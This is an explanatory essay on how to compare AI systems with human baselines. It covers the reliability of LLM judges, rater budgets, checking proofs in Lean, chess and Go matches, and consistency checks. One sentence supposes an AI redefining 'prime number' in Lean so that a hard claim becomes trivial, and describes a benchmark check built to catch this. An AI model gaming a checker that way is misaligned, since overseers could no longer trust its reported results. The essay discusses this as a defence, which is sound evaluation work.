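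G = V(s) / (V(s) + V(si)/N + V(sj)/J + V(rest)/(N × J))

V(s) is the variance due to real differences between the systems. V(si) measures how much the systems' relative scores change from item to item, and V(sj) how much they change from judge to judge. N is the number of items and J the number of judges. G is 1 when the scores reflect only real differences, and researchers often aim for 0.8.

With a single judge, scoring more items does not reduce V(sj). *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the resulting ceiling on G for several benchmarks that use language models as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, G could not exceed 0.60 with one judge. By the formula, two judges would raise the ceiling to 0.75 and three to 0.82. Those figures assume unlimited items. With only 30 items, reaching 0.8 took 25 judges, because having few items also lowers G. On another benchmark,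 AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match what two judges achieved with 30.

The same algebra applies to human judges, but the numbers may differ, and they also depend on which models do the judging. When Anand left out three judges, including a deliberately weak one, MT-Bench's ceiling rose to 0.798 and the ceilings for the other three sets of items rose above 0.8. Asking the judges to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each one, raised the ceiling to 0.986. But with that method a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and adding judges who share a bias like this does not remove it.

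*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) directly compared human and AI raters marking essays. It estimated that with two writing tasks and two raters, G would be 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings has to choose, for example, between one rating on each of 1,000 items and 20 ratings on each of 50. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this choice with simulations based on real ratings.

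Their simulations compare two models. One answers exactly as the human raters do, with the same spread of answers on each item, and the other is a slightly corrupted copy. The first is better by design, so a good evaluation should detect the difference. The researchers repeat the evaluation many times with different numbers of items and raters and calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

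Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that 5 to 10 ratings per item on a numerical scale were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference being tested using mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the human average. That comes to 25,000 ratings, which few test sets have.

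*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget. "Accuracy" compares majority votes, and "total variation" compares the full spread of answers. The last column gives the number of items, which is the budget divided by the number of raters per item.

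| Ratings | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item | Total variation: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code (offensive comments) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

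The best split between items and raters depends on the measure. For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five cases, while total variation needed at least 40 in all five. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that more than ten are often necessary. This is good advice for measuring the range of human opinion, but for accuracy with a fixed budget, three to five raters can be too many, because the same money would buy more items.

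When models are compared by accuracy, it is better to rate more items than to collect more ratings per item, because majority votes hide small differences between models. As more answers go into each vote, even the worse model's most common answer matches the human majority more often. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time when 2,500 comments had one rating each, but only 41% of the time when 25 comments had 100 ratings each, partly because the two models often tied.

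The last column of the table shows why the simulations are not a literal guide to how many items a test needs. Six conversations are too few to judge a chatbot's safety, as is one tweet to judge a classifier. So few items are enough in the simulation because the worse model is a little worse on every item. Real models fail on some kinds of item and not others, and a six-item test would miss most of those failures.

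The recommended number of raters also depends on how the researchers define a reliable result. For total variation on DICES, 80 raters per item gave the lowest p-value, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that its researchers could not afford to collect new ratings, so nobody has checked its recommendations that way.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a different conclusion from the advice to use more than ten raters. They analysed nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by 13 professional translators, drew many smaller studies from these, and checked how often a second study confirmed the first one's ranking. For the same number of ratings, rankings were more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated half as many documents.

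Having the same translator rate every system's translation of a document helped even more. For translations into German, this roughly doubled the chance that a second study would confirm the first, compared with assigning translations at random. A strict translator then lowers every system's score, not just the scores of the systems they happened to rate. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit untrained raters, who may differ more.

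### When the same people rate many items

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person, so 2,500 comments with one rating each represent the views of 2,500 people. Using one rater per item therefore does not contradict the lesson from the 12 experts, that adding people helped but adding questions did not. If a single person rated all 2,500 comments, that person's strictness would affect every label, and adding more comments would not average it out.

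Real evaluations lie between these extremes, because most raters label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this overlap by resampling real ratings in two ways. One method picked raters separately for each item, ignoring which other items they had rated. The other picked a group of raters and kept each person's ratings together across items.

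On DICES, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation did not account for who gave each rating and 0.045 when it did. Both are below 0.05, but the second only barely. The best number of raters per item also rose for some measures, from 40 to 100 in the case of mean absolute error.

The effect was larger for the toxic comments. The original annotators had rated these in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for another three.

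These increases are approximate because the researchers tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. A measure that failed at 250 and passed at 500 might need 260 ratings or 490. The increase from 500 to 2,500 could therefore be from about twofold to tenfold.

Smaller differences between models are much harder to detect. The results above come from simulations in which the researchers randomly changed 30% of the worse model's answers. When they changed 20%, the difference in accuracy on DICES reached statistical significance at 25,000 ratings if the simulation did not account for who gave each rating. If it did, the difference was not significant even at 50,000 ratings, more than DICES contains.

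These simulations share several weaknesses with the earlier ones. The better model still imitates the raters perfectly, and the worse one makes random errors. The researchers also had to reuse the same people's answers. Each toxic comment has only five ratings, so a simulated panel of 40 repeats those five people's answers many times and cannot show how 40 different people would have disagreed.

The studies also compare one model with another, so they apply most directly to the annotators behind an answer key and don't show how many test takers a human baseline needs. But they measure the same mistake as counting 1,200 answers from 12 experts as independent. Analysts can avoid it only if they know which answers came from the same person, and Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit that information.

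## Claims that hold whichever people are chosen

Some claims about AI don't depend on a human average. If a system does something that no person has done, and a computer can confirm the result, the claim holds whichever test takers, annotators or judges a researcher picks.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture is about polynomials, but they had shown that it would also imply a limit on quantum computers. The proof therefore shows that, except on a small fraction of inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports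 that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day.

PSI also has the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the result before he understood the proof, partly because of the Lean check and partly because other experts had already worked through it. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the human score on this problem was zero whichever mathematicians were chosen.

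The result is superhuman in the sense that it went beyond what anyone had done, though Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

A Lean proof settles a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026, and wrote each one in Lean. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture. To guard against cheating, a separate program then checks that the AI addressed exactly the original statement, did not redefine any of its terms and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without the check on definitions, an AI could redefine "prime number" so that a hard claim about primes became trivial.

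None of this shows that the Lean version means what Erdős meant, so Bloom read the machine-translated statements himself. People can disagree about whether the meanings match even when the proof is perfect. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of sets of numbers. It disproved the claim for one meaning of the word and proved it for another, but the claim is still open for a third. Bloom's website lists the problem as solved, though someone who takes "density" in the third sense could fairly object.

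How much of an announcement the computer has checked also matters. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one, while OpenAI claims more in its six papers, including that there are infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, adds that OpenAI gave two separate proofs and that only one had a Lean version. The disproof is therefore secure, but at that point people still had to check the second proof.

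### What a solved problem says about the rest of mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. That is fair for the problems they have solved. But a problem counts as open only if every person has failed to solve it, so the human score on a set of open problems is always 0%. ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite bias, because its makers kept only tasks that people had solved.

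Announcements can also leave out failures. OpenAI's October release of mathematical results is unusually informative because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of these as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

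GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%) of the 68 Erdős conjectures, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt. Four other models settled none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the conjectures as solved, with or without AI, many of them in OpenAI's October release. So "AI can solve famous open problems" was true that autumn, although most models that researchers tested on a fixed list of such problems solved none.

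An AI's failure on a problem shows that it is behind people there only if someone has solved that problem. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems for which mathematicians already had short proofs. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly and the best system answered nine, so at least one person had succeeded on each of the three problems that Astra missed. The test favours people by design, because it includes only problems they had already solved, but it rules out the claim that Astra was better than mathematicians at every task.

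### Games against the best people

In chess and Go the rules decide who won, so nobody has to judge the moves. Chess ratings come entirely from results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.64, and one rated 400 points higher has an expected score of 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. Beating weak opponents therefore adds little to a rating, whereas in an ordinary comparison an AI looks better if the people tested are weak.

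The natural test of a claim of superhuman play is a match against the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, which proved that a machine could win a match against the best player. But the result was weak evidence that the machine was the better player, because two equal players who draw half their games each have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match.

Later results were much harder to attribute to luck. Around the start of 2017, a version of Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without losing one. If each game had been an even contest, the chance of winning all 60 would have been about one in a billion billion.

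How far chess programs are ahead of people is harder to establish than whether they are ahead. The best programs are rated above 3,500 on lists for chess programs, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. But the programs on those lists play each other, not people, and ratings predict results only among players who are connected by games, either directly or through shared opponents. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about their games with each other.

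A winning record also shows only how well a program plays against the kinds of opponent it has played. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that was far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. He used a strategy that another computer program had helped to find.

### Scoring above everyone

Most abilities have no world championship, but an AI can still score so high that the choice of human baseline doesn't matter. Its score dominates a group if it is higher than every member's score. In the earlier example, five people scored 55, 62, 68, 75 and 90. Suppose the first three are students and the other two are professionals. The majority vote and union score below are also invented, but five people with these scores could produce them.

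| Human baseline | Score | AI that scores 80 | AI that scores 93 | AI that scores 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the students | 61.7 | Above | Above | Above |
| Mean of all five | 70 | Above | Above | Above |
| Mean of the professionals | 82.5 | Below | Above | Above |
| Majority vote | 84 | Below | Above | Above |
| Best person | 90 | Below | Above | Above |
| Union score | 97 | Below | Below | Above |

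Whether the AI that scores 80 is superhuman depends on the baseline. The AI that scores 93 outscores each of the five people, so it counts as superhuman whether the baseline is any one of them or any average of their scores. Together, though, the five people solved more than it did, and only the AI that scores 98 beats that combined result as well.

An AI that outscores every expert on a panel may still be worse than many experts who weren't tested. If 22% of all experts in a field could beat the AI, a random panel of 12 would include none of them about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of experts could beat it, the AI would have to outscore every one of about 300 randomly chosen experts.

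The AI's score also varies between runs, so a careful claim would use the lowest one. GPT-6 Astra's lead on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels does not amount to dominance, because the baseline on each level was a median. Claude Fable 5 comes closer on FrontierMath, where it scored far above the estimate for eight human teams combined. Even dominance does not make up for a bad test, such as one whose answers the AI saw in training.

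### Finding mistakes without an answer key

Pelrine's wins revealed errors in the Go program that had gone unnoticed because it usually won. Once a system is better than its judges, they need another way to find such errors. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for contradictions. Researchers ask the system related questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other, rather than judging whether a single answer is right.

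Some chess programs estimate the winning chances of the player about to move. Swapping the colours of all the pieces and flipping the board from top to bottom gives an equivalent position with the other player to move, so the estimate should stay the same. If a program gives 60% for one version and 90% for the other, at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, and we can tell this without knowing who is winning.

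The same idea applies to forecasts. The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add to 100%. If a forecaster gives 70% and 40%, the total is 110%, so at least one of the two numbers is off by at least 5 points. Likewise, a flood cannot be more likely by 2028 than by 2030. Fluri and colleagues found violations in every area they examined.

A contradiction does not show which answer is wrong, and consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the first of these forecasting checks perfectly. Some contradictions come only from random variation between runs, which averaging several answers can reduce. A system that fails a check may still be better than people, who also contradict themselves. To find out whether the system contradicts itself less than people do, researchers would have to give people the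 same checks, and the result would again depend on whom they tested.

### When raters hide how good an AI is

An AI can be better than people and still tie or lose in an evaluation, for example because the answer key has errors. Suppose annotators got 8 of 100 answers wrong. A system that answers everything correctly scores 92. An expert who gets 90 of the other 92 items right, and shares the annotators' mistake on 6 of the 8, scores 96 despite being right on at most 92 items.

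Even tests written by specialists have had errors on this scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, though some of those errors may not have changed an answer.

Capped scores hide the size of large leads. On an ARC-AGI-3 level, an AI that needs half as many actions as the human baseline would score 400% by the formula, but the cap limits it to 115%. Treating inter-rater agreement as a ceiling has a similar effect, because people stop looking for improvement at the point where a model may be overtaking the raters.

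If judges don't understand the work, their ratings can hide an AI's lead. By the earlier formula for win rates, an AI that is better on every task wins 90% of comparisons if judges notice the difference in 80% of pairs, but only 55% if the work is so advanced that they notice it in 10%. The AI would then look barely better than people. Finding a better panel may be difficult; Aaronson, for example, remarks that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

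### Work that people still have to judge

Computer checking can settle whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is well explained or properly credits earlier work. In First Proof, 30 experts graded solutions on all three. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The best system got nine problems right, but about a third of its responses received negative average scores because of weak exposition.

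Judging importance and originality also requires human opinion. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians rank the significance of each problem in its collection of open problems. Bloom calls his selection of Erdős problems personal and subjective, and another mathematician would have chosen a different list. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a small change to an old method.

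Outside mathematics, events eventually show whether a forecast was right, and a biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was. The correct answer in these cases does not depend on raters, although any comparison with forecasters or doctors still depends on which ones are chosen. No such test exists for the style of a translation, the quality of a short story, the clarity of a care plan or the harm in a joke.

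This kind of work is likely to matter more in future comparisons. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an argument by its researcher Greg Burnham that new reasoning benchmarks cannot combine text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform AI. A short, text-only test on which experts still beat AI will therefore be hard to grade and will usually need human judges.
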